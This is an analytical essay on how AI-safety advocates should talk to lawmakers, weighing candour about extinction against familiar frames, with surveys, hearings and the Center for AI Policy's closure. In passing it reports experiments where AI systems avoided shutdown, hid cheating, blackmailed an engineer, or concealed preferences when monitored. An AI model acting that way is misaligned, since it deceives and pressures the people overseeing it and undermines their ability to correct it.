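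He thinks people notice when a speaker argues from an issue the speaker considers secondary. The argument tends to come out slightly wrong, for the same reasons the speaker considers the issue secondary. Suppose an advocate who fears superintelligence warns a staffer that terrorists could use AI to make a virus, and the staffer asks whether laboratories could solve this by screening orders for synthetic DNA. A biosecurity specialist would welcome the question, but the advocate has to explain why screening wouldn't be enough and why Congress should limit AI training anyway. The staffer may decide that the advocate is confused or hiding something, and either conclusion makes the advocate less useful as a source.

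Soares thinks advocates don't need to start with familiar problems like deepfakes, because speaking frankly in Washington has gone better for him than talking about deepfakes. Starting with familiar problems also leads to the wrong laws, since a rule against deepfakes does nothing to stop a company from building superintelligence. It is also slow. In 2025, heads of AI companies were saying that AI might outperform human AI researchers within one to four years, which would leave little time to persuade officials this way.

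This criticism doesn't apply to someone who really considers bioterrorism the most urgent danger. Soares accepts that bioterrorism and job losses are real problems, but he objects to people using them to hide their main concern.

Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), give an example from a Senate hearing. Sam Altman had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A senator asked whether he had meant the effect on jobs. Altman didn't correct him and discussed employment, so the senator had no reason to give up his much milder reading of the warning.

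In a comment on Soares's essay, a former PauseAI organizer described how the indirect approach failed with the public. The organizer had expected people who supported a pause for any reason to become concerned about extinction later, much as some people who turn vegan for the environment come to care about animals. PauseAI got its material into a Facebook group of about 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI, but nobody from the group joined. Campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The organizer now wants PauseAI to lead with extinction in everything it does, including protests about narrower issues such as a company's broken promises. This is one person's recollection, and artists on Facebook are a different audience from congressional staffers, but the organizer tried the indirect approach for about a year before giving it up.

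Soares suspects that many advocates have never fairly tested how officials respond to a plain statement of the danger, and that they mistake their own discomfort at saying something far from the social consensus for evidence that officials would react badly. An advocate who mumbles apologetically about extinction and gets a polite change of subject may take this as confirmation, even though the official may have been reacting to the delivery.

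### What officials and endorsers told Soares

Soares's best-known example comes from a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but their boldest suggestion was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that they had a much bigger worry, which was that AI could improve itself, become superintelligent and wipe out humanity, in a process that could start within three years. Soares says the other guests told him afterwards that they were surprised. He says they have been more direct at later meetings, and the results look good to him.

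The story shows that guests who worked on AI badly misjudged one politician. It doesn't show that plain speech persuades, because the politician already held the view the guests were too timid to express. Soares can't share the details of most such conversations, and he acknowledges the suspicion that politicians at these dinners say what they think their supporters want to hear.

Soares puts more weight on the endorsements for the book, which argues without much hedging that superintelligence would kill everyone. By his account, he and Yudkowsky emailed celebrities they didn't know and heard back from few. Most people working in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials. But of about seven national security professionals they approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most people they could reach through a distant acquaintance, such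 as the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church, also said yes.

Five out of seven is a high rate for a book with that title. But most of the endorsers with government backgrounds listed on the book's site have left those posts, so they can speak without answering to voters or a superior. Some of them call the book important without accepting its conclusion. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, wrote that he was "skeptical" that AI development was heading toward extinction but thought the proposals deserved serious consideration. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but as of mid-2025 none of them would do so in public.

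One commenter thought officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that staffers had been receptive to him since the summer of 2023, which was why he proposed the book to Yudkowsky. He also credited experiments in which AI systems avoided shutdown or hid their cheating, and the blunt advocates who described those experiments to members of Congress. But AI kept improving while those advocates were working, so his anecdotes can't show how much of the change came from better AI and how much from advocacy.

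### Whether the drafters of SB 1047 were already candid

Some of Soares's friends helped draft SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He had advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and to write rules strong enough to prevent it. One of them took the veto as proof that Soares was wrong, since a slightly weaker bill might have passed.

Soares drew the opposite lesson. He noticed that Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would put the United States behind China, and that JD Vance said it would protect established companies from new competitors. Both were talking about AI as an ordinary industry, so in his view the warning about extinction had never reached them. He thinks the bill contributed to this, because people who believed that everyone was about to die would hardly ask companies for annual safety reports, and a politician who hears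 both things may suspect a hidden motive. His summary understates what the bill would have done, since it would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down and let the state's attorney general sue them. But its text mentioned mass casualties, not extinction.

A critic in the comments replied that the drafters he knew were already candid, and were happy to say it was ridiculous that AI companies faced no constraints that might help "mitigate extreme risks from their work." Soares thought even that sentence was timid. He argued that people use the word "risks" for things that probably won't happen, and that nobody in a car speeding toward a cliff proposes a discussion of "gravity risks." The phrase also lets a speaker treat the danger as tiny at one time and large at another. And saying something when asked, or in private, takes less courage than writing it into a bill.

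The critic also asked whose vote a stronger bill would have won. The companies and investors who lobbied against SB 1047 would have had more to attack, and some supporters might have left. Soares had no strong view on whether a blunter bill would have passed. He recalled telling the drafters that it would probably have a worse chance but do more for the public conversation, though he warned that this memory could be hindsight. His advice is therefore of limited use to someone trying to pass a particular bill this year, and makes more sense for someone who thinks no bill likely to pass this year would be strong enough.

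Soares later asked the friend which of the book's endorsements would most impress Washington. The friend said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" his picture of the Overton window, but he still wasn't sure that SB 1047 should have been bolder. A blunt message might work in 2025 even if it would have failed in 2023.

### ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI has tried to make plain speaking a routine that ordinary staff can follow. Its *The Direct Institutional Plan* has two steps. Advocates first design policies aimed at superintelligence and the technologies that would lead to it. These include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a prohibition on dangerous abilities such as automated AI research, and a licensing system for advanced AI. Advocates then inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants, and journalists,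 and ask each to take a position.

ControlAI's plan assumes that most politicians have never heard the argument. Gabriel Alfour, who originated the plan, complains in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* that most AI policy organizations act as if the hard part were persuasion, and so worry a lot about respectability. Before ControlAI started the plan, he says, many policy experts warned that politicians could not hear about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation. Miotti and colleagues report that most of the lawmakers ControlAI meets had never had extinction risk explained to them or heard of the Center for AI Safety's statement.

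ControlAI asks for a public position to create common knowledge, which means that people know something, know that others know it, and know that those others know this too. Thirty legislators might each worry about superintelligence but stay quiet because they assume their colleagues would find the worry odd. A private briefing can strengthen each one's worry without changing what any of them says in public. If they sign a public list, each can see the other 29 names and knows the others can see them too, so speaking up is less risky. This would help with the members who praised Soares's book only in private.

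Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argues that each supporter makes the next one a little easier to recruit, and that lawmakers in one country take the subject more seriously when they learn that dozens in another have signed. That seems plausible, but a public list also shows who hasn't signed. If the first 20 names in Congress all came from one party, people would see the cause as partisan.

ControlAI's emphasis on extinction shapes how it measures its work. It counts a lawmaker's public declaration only if the lawmaker explicitly mentions AI extinction risk or preventing superintelligence, and only after a ControlAI briefing. It counts staff time spent promoting concern about job losses or autonomous weapons as a failure. It hasn't always worked this way, and one of its first campaigns, in 2023 and 2024, was against deepfakes. A critic on LessWrong has accused its leaders of deliberately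 conflating extinction with other AI risks. Miotti answered with a list of articles, speeches and testimony about extinction going back to 2023. The list shows that they talked about extinction throughout, but not why they also campaigned on deepfakes. Miotti and colleagues say that campaign was sincere and that they narrowed their focus at the end of 2024.

The statement that more than 100 UK lawmakers have signed so far is milder than the plan. It notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction a global priority, and says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" but doesn't ask for a ban. A lawmaker can sign it without personally predicting extinction, so ControlAI combines a blunt briefing with a fairly moderate first request.

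### Why a ban needs the real reason

Advocates will later have to ask policymakers for more. Miotti and colleagues argue that a government can't carry out an international ban on superintelligence half-heartedly. It would have to slow the improvement of general-purpose AI, give up economic and military advantages, and offer rewards or threaten penalties to countries that refused to join. At each stage, officials would feel pressure to accept a weaker measure. Miotti and colleagues think officials could resist that pressure only if they understood that the ban's purpose is human survival.

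A lesser danger justifies only a lesser policy. A senator who opposes advanced AI because of deepfakes can vote for a law against deepfakes and consider the problem solved. One who worries about jobs might accept a retraining program. Neither has a reason to stop the development of advanced AI and give up the new medicines or military lead over China it could bring. The case for stating the danger plainly is much weaker when advocates are asking for something modest. Members of Congress who worry about hackers can support better testing of AI models, and the testing may be just as useful as if they had worried about extinction.

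Miotti and colleagues also expect less opposition than most campaigns face, because almost nobody wants to die, whatever their party or income. A reader of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a discussion of their proposal, disagreed, drawing on the distinction between mistake theory, which attributes political disagreement to ignorance or error, and conflict theory, which attributes it to opposed interests. Briefings can correct ignorance, but they do much less to move a company that expects to profit from building superintelligence and thinks it can do so safely.

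ControlAI's account of expert opinion is also easy to misread. Miotti and colleagues write that the only way to avoid extinction "on which experts can truly form a consensus" is not to build superintelligence. In a footnote, they explain that many experts have ideas for building it safely, but that none of these ideas has broad support. A staffer who heard only the main sentence would probably think experts had agreed on a ban.

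### Candour without certainty

Soares uses "courage" to mean saying in plain language what one thinks the real problem is. He says he is not advising people to sound certain, though the title of his book gives that impression. He thinks an advocate can name the problem while telling a senator "you don't have to agree with me" and offering to work together where their interests overlap. He judges a speaker by whether they have named the key issue and said how serious they think it is, not by how much alarm they cause.

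Soares considers "I'm not talking about a tiny risk" acceptable if the speaker believes it. He objects to telling an official that "we can all agree" terrorists shouldn't get help from AI with bioweapons when the speaker's main fear is superintelligence. He also objects to arguing that even a very small chance deserves attention because the consequences would be so huge, if the speaker thinks the chance is substantial. Another commenter added that people hear that argument about many things and have learned to ignore it. A third noticed that Soares's good examples all begin with "I" or describe the speaker's own view, which leaves the listener free to disagree, while the bad ones press the listener to go along.

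People who think extinction is much less likely than Soares does can also follow this advice. One commenter rejects the claim in the book's title but endorsed the approach. An advocate can say with full conviction that the threat is real and that society should do more about it, without predicting that everyone will die.

Candour about the danger doesn't settle what to ask policymakers for. Another commenter, writing from the viewpoint of someone who puts the risk at 25 percent, said he couldn't honestly tell officials that "this is ridiculous and should stop," because many ways of stopping might make things worse. He compared this to Iranian leftists who were right that the Shah's regime should end but did not foresee what would replace it. A reader replied that people in his position often leave out the most important part, that they would stop AI development if they knew a good way to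 do it. The commenter agreed that he had sometimes made that mistake and said he now tries to say so more consistently.

ControlAI is similarly frank about its own prospects. Miotti and colleagues give their plan about a 10 percent chance of success with $50 million a year and about 30 percent with $500 million, and say these figures come mostly from gut feeling.

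## The case for starting from what an office already cares about

A House staffer drafting a bill on chatbots and children will make time for anyone who can improve it. The member has already decided that the subject matters, and voters have written in about it. An advocate who opens with superintelligence has half an hour to create that interest, and even a worried staffer may do nothing. Some advocates would therefore start by discussing the bill.

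Working with an advocate on the bill also helps the staffer judge the advocate. The staffer can check whether the advocate correctly described how a chatbot verifies a user's age, but can't check a claim about AI systems that nobody has built. After a few accurate answers, the staffer has some reason to trust the advocate on harder questions. A familiar issue also usually gives the member something to do, such as offering an amendment or questioning a company at a hearing. Advocates can honestly work on an issue if they think it's a real problem, even if they don't think it's the worst one.

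### Which dangers move the public

In 2026 a technology founder new to AI safety made a broader version of this case on LessWrong. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that advocates lead with the danger least likely to make people act. The founder thinks extinction deserves serious work and praises ControlAI for using it to win over UK parliamentarians. The essay is about voters, who can pressure politicians if something moves them to write letters, sign petitions or change their votes.

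The founder relies most on a randomized trial of 3,467 British adults run by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements. The researchers measured how willing people were to act after reading about harms from AI. On their index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the scores are relative, so the 14 probably doesn't mean that 14 percent of people would act on extinction. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, also included experiments in the United States, but the founder knows of no representative American study of this kind.

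The founder also compares a march with a petition. About 300 people joined PauseAI's London march in February 2026, which the group called a major step forward. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition that stopped a data center in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition is much easier than marching, and the Pennsylvanians were opposing a specific local decision.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) offers three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction might fail. The first is that people avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, and people defend themselves by holding more tightly to what they already believe. The second is exponential growth bias, which leads people to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. Something that doubles every four months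 is eight times as large after one year and 512 times as large after three, which few people would guess. A forecast that AI systems will rapidly improve themselves therefore feels unrealistic. The third is the self-reference effect. People remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to their own lives, which is hard to do with an AI takeover because nobody has lived through one.

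The founder's essay replaces Trippenbach and colleagues' third reason with a different one, that stories need a hero or a victim and extinction leaves nobody to rescue. The replacement may be true, but they didn't write it.

Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an obvious counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that helped change public opinion even though it reminded millions of viewers that they could die. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. This is a reasonable answer, but it weakens their first explanation. If people could face nuclear war because it seemed real to them, fear of death alone doesn't stop people from acting, and advocates need to make the danger from AI more concrete.

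Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, each respondent saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and those about existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme in every demographic group, but in the results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

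This method ranks messages without measuring how well any of them works, so even the theme in last place could persuade people. Each theme has only three messages, so one bad message can lower its ranking a lot, as happened to the mental health theme with a line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Picking a message in an online survey also doesn't show that someone would call their representative. In focus groups, for example, people cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain.

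### The reported fall from 67 to 36 percent

The most striking number in the founder's essay is hard to trace. The founder writes that the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people and found that concern about loss of control had fallen from 67 to 36 percent in two years. The essay doesn't include the question's wording or identify the earlier survey. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the press release for the survey, doesn't mention such a fall. Its main figures are the shares of people worried about AI replacing human relationships (60 percent) and causing mass unemployment (57 percent).

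In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. A single survey can't show a trend unless an earlier one asked similar people the same questions. Trippenbach and Scala both work at Seismic, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same survey as evidence that concern about loss of control is "holding steady" at around 60 percent. The two descriptions can both be right only if they refer to different questions.

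Small choices can change such figures a lot. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69 percent of 1,509 American adults were concerned about this in the summer of 2025. Leaving out the 28 percent who were only "somewhat concerned" lowers the total to 41 percent, a change almost as large as the one in the essay, without any change in opinion. In the same poll, Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* puts concern at 85 percent. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* calls for better ways to study how people's views evolve, and until those exist, claims about trends deserve caution. The concern certainly hasn't disappeared. GZERO Media (2026) lists loss of human control among the most common worries in an international poll.

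Even if the fall was real, the survey couldn't show that talk of extinction caused it. Over those two years, many people also started using chatbots every day and may have found them less frightening than they expected. The founder says only that concern fell "despite" more talk of extinction. He or she also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms.

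### Adding an incident that has already happened

The best evidence on the order of topics comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how much they like what they hear. Engagious started with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children because it expected that discussing these first would earn the credibility needed to talk about catastrophe.

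This wasn't enough in the first round. The script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Before the second round, more details of the July attack on Hugging Face came out. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the attack, which most participants hadn't heard about. Many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

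A conservative staffer may react as these participants did if an advocate opens by listing the company heads who signed the 2023 statement. But the second script differed in other ways too, including an open admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the attack may not explain the whole improvement. Engagious also reports no test that put catastrophe first, so the results support using a real incident more strongly than they support leaving extinction until later.

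Participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included federal testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific rules like these than "more regulation" in general. An advocate asking for one of these policies may not need to convince a staffer about superintelligence first.

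### Four frames compared

Advocates in Washington often begin with China, children, jobs, or cyberattacks and bioweapons. Each frame makes some requests easier and others harder.

| Frame | Policies it supports | What it can work against |
|---|---|---|
| National security and China | Chip export controls, better security at AI companies, government testing | Limits on American companies, agreements with China |
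| Child safety | Age limits on companion chatbots, liability for harmful products | Attention to models that companies use only internally |
| Jobs | Retraining, income support, a public share of AI profits | Slower AI development, if voters come to depend on its profits |
| Cyberattacks and bioweapons | Testing before release, incident reports, limits on who can use a model | Freely downloadable models, attention to dangers inside the developer |

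The China frame has the least predictable effect. A member who fears that China will overtake the United States might vote to keep advanced chips out of China, or to remove every rule that slows American companies. Some of the conservative men in Engagious' groups worried that American rules would not constrain China. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, so an advocate can answer this objection by proposing one.

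Child safety has support in both parties. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, and child-safety groups have helped defend state AI laws. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about children varied least in how well they worked, which makes them a safe choice. But a company could follow every rule on children's chatbots and still build a superintelligence it never releases to the public.

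Framing AI as a jobs issue can lead to proposals that have little to do with safety. According to the founder's essay, both Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving the public a stake in AI companies in June 2026. A public stake might share the gains from AI more fairly, but it would also give voters a financial reason to want the companies to grow quickly.

Cyberattacks and bioweapons are the concerns closest to what most of these advocates fear, because testing a model for dangerous abilities can also help people judge whether they could control it. But this frame usually attributes the danger to criminals or foreign governments, so a member of Congress may think a company only needs to choose its customers carefully. Advocates can answer this with the Hugging Face attack, in which no outsider misused OpenAI's agents.

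### A hearing about China that turned to loss of control

In June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. The blogger thezvi went through it member by member in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Most of the discussion was about beating China, but several members raised loss of control without prompting from an advocate.

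The three witnesses framed competition with China differently. Thomas Mahnken, a defense strategist, described a contest for technical dominance. When a member asked what mistakes Congress might make, he named weak export controls and too much regulation. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, said America had to win the race and also "get safety right." He asked for tighter export controls and more government testing, and said AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a data center" might be possible by late 2026 or early 2027. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official at the AI Policy Network, distinguished the ordinary race for economic and military power from a race to superintelligence, in which he thought any country could lose control. He wanted to keep competing with China while holding narrow talks with it about the worst risks.

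Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, opened with a film clip that he said showed a "rogue AI army" free of human control. He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. The bill would require such systems to share human values and obey the laws that apply to people. thezvi agreed with the aim but pointed out that nobody knows how to ensure either.

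Republicans raised similar concerns. Neal Dunn of Florida asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer, and about models that behave normally for months before turning harmful. Clark said testing could help. "I'm not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked about AI systems that do their own research and development. Dusty Johnson of South Dakota asked whether safety would slow the country down. Clark answered that airbags and seat belts had helped sell cars, but Mahnken said too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down. According to Transformer, Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members.

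Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked the most direct question about superintelligence. She called it one of the largest existential threats and asked whether China, Russia or the United States itself might lose control of it. But she had asked about other subjects first and left no time for an answer. Seth Moulton of Massachusetts proposed an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI. Beall began with missiles and autonomous weapons, and time ran out just as he reached superintelligence. Advocates who save their main concern for the end of a half-hour meeting also risk running out of time to discuss it.

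That week, Krishnamoorthi and the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act to stop federal agencies from using Chinese AI models. The AGI Safety Act was still only a plan, and Congress was still considering a moratorium on state AI laws. The China frame had let members talk about loss of control, but that week's bill was about China. This isn't surprising, since banning a list of foreign products is much easier to draft than a law requiring machines to share human values.

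### Why an advocate has to ask

The House roundtable of April 2026 shows how hard it is to guess what a member cares about. John McGuire and Eli Crane are both Republicans and former Navy SEALs. McGuire worried about AI blocking military action, while Crane asked whether the race to develop AI meant that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction." An advocate who prepared the same national security pitch for both would probably have misjudged one of them.

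Rep. Dave Min's office posted an article that describes other worries. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised AI's energy consumption and its use in the war with Iran. Mythos, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected customers because of its hacking ability, alarmed many members. Min, who represents a California district, feared "a revolution" if Congress didn't prepare for AI's effects on voters. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible rules in time. Eric Burlison of Missouri was more enthusiastic, comparing one company's automated factories to Star Trek and asking how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

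An advocate can read a member's bills and speeches before a meeting and ask the staffer what the office hears about AI. The advocate might learn that the member already worries about extinction, in which case starting with deepfakes would waste time.

People at the roundtable could also agree on a policy without agreeing on the danger. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said of AI, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He still wanted the government to seriously fund AI safety research.

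### Choosing an order without hiding a belief

Soares objects that starting with familiar problems leads to laws that don't address superintelligence. The founder replies that narrow laws can be broadened later. After the British teenager Molly Russell died, public anger at harmful content on social media helped produce the Online Safety Act, and ministers later extended it to AI chatbots. The founder hopes that testing, incident reports and independent oversight could similarly spread from consumer products to the most advanced AI, but calls this the least proven part of the argument.

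The British example is weak evidence that a child-safety law can grow into one about catastrophe. The act grew, but it still covers what people encounter online and doesn't limit what companies may train. California doesn't show this either, because it passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025 and, in the same session, a separate law that dealt directly with catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Before supporting a narrower bill, advocates can check whether it would do anything about a dangerous model that its developer never releases. If it wouldn't, the bill may still be worth passing, but they shouldn't count it as progress on loss of control.

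A hidden motive is a more serious problem. On the EA Forum copy of *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, one commenter called the arguments about extinction risk wrong and said they would not join a movement focused only on extinction, but would join one that dealt with harms already visible. Advocates could work with this person on those harms, but if they hid that they mainly feared extinction, the commenter would have good reason to feel used on finding out. A staffer who had vouched for the advocates to a member of Congress would have more to lose.

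Concealment also misleads policymakers about what experts think. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats difficulty in talking about existential risk as a danger in itself. It cites an argument that climate scientists may understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. An expert who does this may keep a little more credibility, but if most experts do it, officials will conclude that experts aren't very worried.

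Clark's testimony shows how tailoring a message can turn into leaving out something important. He began with competition and then raised safety, an ordinary choice of order. But when Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, asked about workers losing their jobs to automation, he talked about helping them adapt. thezvi complained that Clark ignored his own chief executive's prediction that AI could automate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. If Clark shared that view, he left out the most important part of the answer to a direct question. But he may have disagreed with the prediction or thought it too uncertain for a hearing.

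Advocates can also put their real concern in terms that an office already uses. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, divides loss of control into three degrees (deviation, bounded and strict). It plots 12 scenarios by how severe and how lasting they would be, using economic impact as a stand-in for harm. Congressional offices routinely think about economic damage, so this could help a staffer see how a small failure differs from an irreversible one. The scales are arbitrary, and money is a poor measure of human extinction, but the approach is open about what worries advocates.

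An advocate who wants to begin with hacking can do something similar in a meeting by saying, "I work on AI because I'm afraid people could lose control of it. Today I'd like to talk about hacking, because your boss is on Armed Services and could ask the Pentagon about it next week." The staffer then knows what the advocate believes and can ask about it or move on. Stating that belief first takes about ten seconds, so the advocate doesn't have to hope, as Tokuda did, that there will be time for it at the end.

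## The case that votes, money and relationships matter more than wording

An advocate can open a meeting well and still lose the office's support a week later, when the member asks who else backs the bill and whether it can pass. Jason Green-Lowe, the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, says one of the most common questions in his meetings was what some other group thought of his policy. In a series of 2025 posts, written as his organization ran out of money, he argued that people who fear AI had spent too much effort deciding what the government should do and too little building support for it.

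### Policies without champions

Green-Lowe argues that good technical ideas tend to spread by themselves. If someone finds a way to make a model follow instructions more reliably, companies will use it because customers want such models. But companies will fight a rule that delays a profitable model, however good the case for it, because they keep most of the profit from an early release and share the danger with everyone else. So a committee chair who takes them on needs allies more than another paper.

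He also thinks many policies fail because nobody in Congress has time for them. A staffer who worked 3,000 hours a year on six policy areas, with 20 topics in each area and 25 proposals on each topic, would have one hour a year for each proposal, and perhaps half of that after interruptions. In practice, most proposals get no time and a few get weeks, so it helps an advocate a great deal to know the staffer well enough to get a proposal among those few.

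Green-Lowe calls a policy "orphaned" if researchers have worked it out but no politician champions it. The Nucleic Acid Screening Act of 2024 was nearly orphaned. It would have spent $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check who their customers are, in case terrorists used AI to design a bioweapon. He says his center was the only organization listed as an endorser, and an office that sees one endorsement may conclude that experts don't consider the problem important.

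He expresses the value of AI policy work as Q × P, where Q is the quality of the ideas and P is the power of the advocacy behind them. By this formula, even good ideas are worth nothing if there is no advocacy behind them. He estimated that the United States had three AI policy researchers for every advocate and thought the ratio should be reversed.

The formula doesn't show this. The product is also zero if Q is zero, and neither factor was zero in 2025. To decide where the next person should work, we need to know how much they would add to each factor. Suppose each of 100 people adds either one unit of quality as a researcher or one unit of power as an advocate. With 75 researchers and 25 advocates, the product is 1,875. An even split gives 2,500, a third more, so on these assumptions some researchers should switch. But 25 researchers and 75 advocates also give 1,875. The answer depends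 on how productive the two kinds of work are, which nobody has measured.

Q can also be negative. Stronger advocacy for a harmful policy does more harm, which is one reason funders hesitate. Green-Lowe replies that the basic policies are clearly worth having, since they mostly require a developer to consult an outside party, such as an auditor, insurer or regulator, before releasing a billion-dollar model. The two factors also overlap, because drafting the bills that staffers request takes both a researcher's knowledge and an advocate's sense of what an office can use.

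*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, supports Green-Lowe's side with a rough count of policymakers concerned about AI risk. It sorts policymakers into those who know that serious people are worried, those who are convinced themselves, those who work on the problem, and those who will make some personal sacrifice to do so. The author found that 40 current members, about 7 percent of Congress, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, but only about three were in the last group.

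Experts have recommended DNA screening for years, and the Trump administration's own AI plan mentioned it, but it is still not mandatory. This is the best evidence offered that a lack of ideas isn't what holds policy back. Industry opposition or a crowded calendar could also explain the delay, though, and more conversations with policymakers would do little about either.

The essay also explains why relationships might matter more than a well-made pitch. People rarely change their minds after one conversation, so the author expects a single half-hour meeting to achieve almost nothing. Policymakers are persuaded when several people they trust independently raise the same problem. The author therefore thinks repetition is most of the job, although researchers prize novelty and funders often see repetition as waste. The author runs an advocacy organization and admits to having an interest in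 making this argument.

### Two years at the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, and it did not have ten staff until January 2025. As a 501(c)(4) organization, it could lobby freely and endorse candidates. In April 2024 it published a model bill, the Responsible AI Act. A year later it revised the bill to appeal more to Republicans, giving more work to private auditors and less to a new bureaucracy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to pass an audit, and a small government office could block a release if it found the audit inadequate. The bill would also let groups of people sue over an AI disaster that caused at least $1 billion in damage.

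The center's staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. Green-Lowe says they met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. That is between 50 and 60 meetings a quarter, so he must mean a fairly small group of specialists rather than an aide in each of the 535 offices. To meet new staffers, the center also hosted happy hours and panels on subjects such as AI and music.

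Three offices accepted the center's edits to their bills, but none of those bills passed. Green-Lowe won't name the offices because that would break Washington's norms, so outsiders can't check how much the edits mattered. Other offices invited the center to suggest additions to the annual defense and spending bills. Green-Lowe hoped these contacts would be useful after a frightening incident, when Congress might want a bill that was ready to use. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 may have been such an incident, but by then the center no longer existed.

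In February 2025, 14 university teams demonstrated dangerous uses of AI to staffers on Capitol Hill. *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI, Feb 2025*, an account by the MIT student group MAIA, describes two of the exhibits. One was a system that collected public information about a business, then called it and held a conversation in a synthetic voice. The students pointed out that someone could use it to flood congressional offices with fake constituent calls, a danger that any staffer who answers the phone can easily understand. The other was based on research in which an AI model hid its preferences when it detected that people were monitoring it.

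A demonstration like this can replace several steps of an argument, because staffers don't have to take the advocate's word that the system works. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, gave opening remarks and toured the exhibits, and he has since attended other events on AI safety. The students' requests were less well suited to the event, because they were a lot to raise with someone walking past a table. They included watermarks for synthetic voices, outside audits, proof of safety before development begins and international standards.

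### Why the center closed

The center closed because it couldn't raise enough money. Green-Lowe blamed funders who prefer research. One of his former colleagues agreed in part, estimating that less than 3 percent of AI safety funding goes to advocacy and that the main funders employ four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. The colleague had first assumed this bias was the main cause, but became less sure after talking to people who knew the funders.

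Several of them blame the closure mainly on the center's own mistakes. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. The colleague concedes that nobody really knows how much the center achieved. Some funders also feared that clumsy advocacy would make AI safety a partisan issue or exhaust staffers' patience with the subject. Many foundations can't give to a 501(c)(4).

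The head of CeSIA, an outside observer, thought the center's strategy was sound and couldn't explain why it went unfunded. But at least one funder that took advocacy seriously, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had supported the center more than once. Funders may well undervalue advocacy, but this closure is poor evidence that they do, because a donor who liked advocacy could still have had doubts about this group.

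### Two spending networks and their win rates

Within a few months, much larger sums were available for influencing elections. Public First, which wants stricter AI rules, and Leading the Future, which wants lighter ones, both spend through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterms, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which favors lighter AI rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit, which reported these totals with two races still uncalled. The win rates were 59 percent and 85 percent, but the difference doesn't show that the money for lighter rules was better spent.

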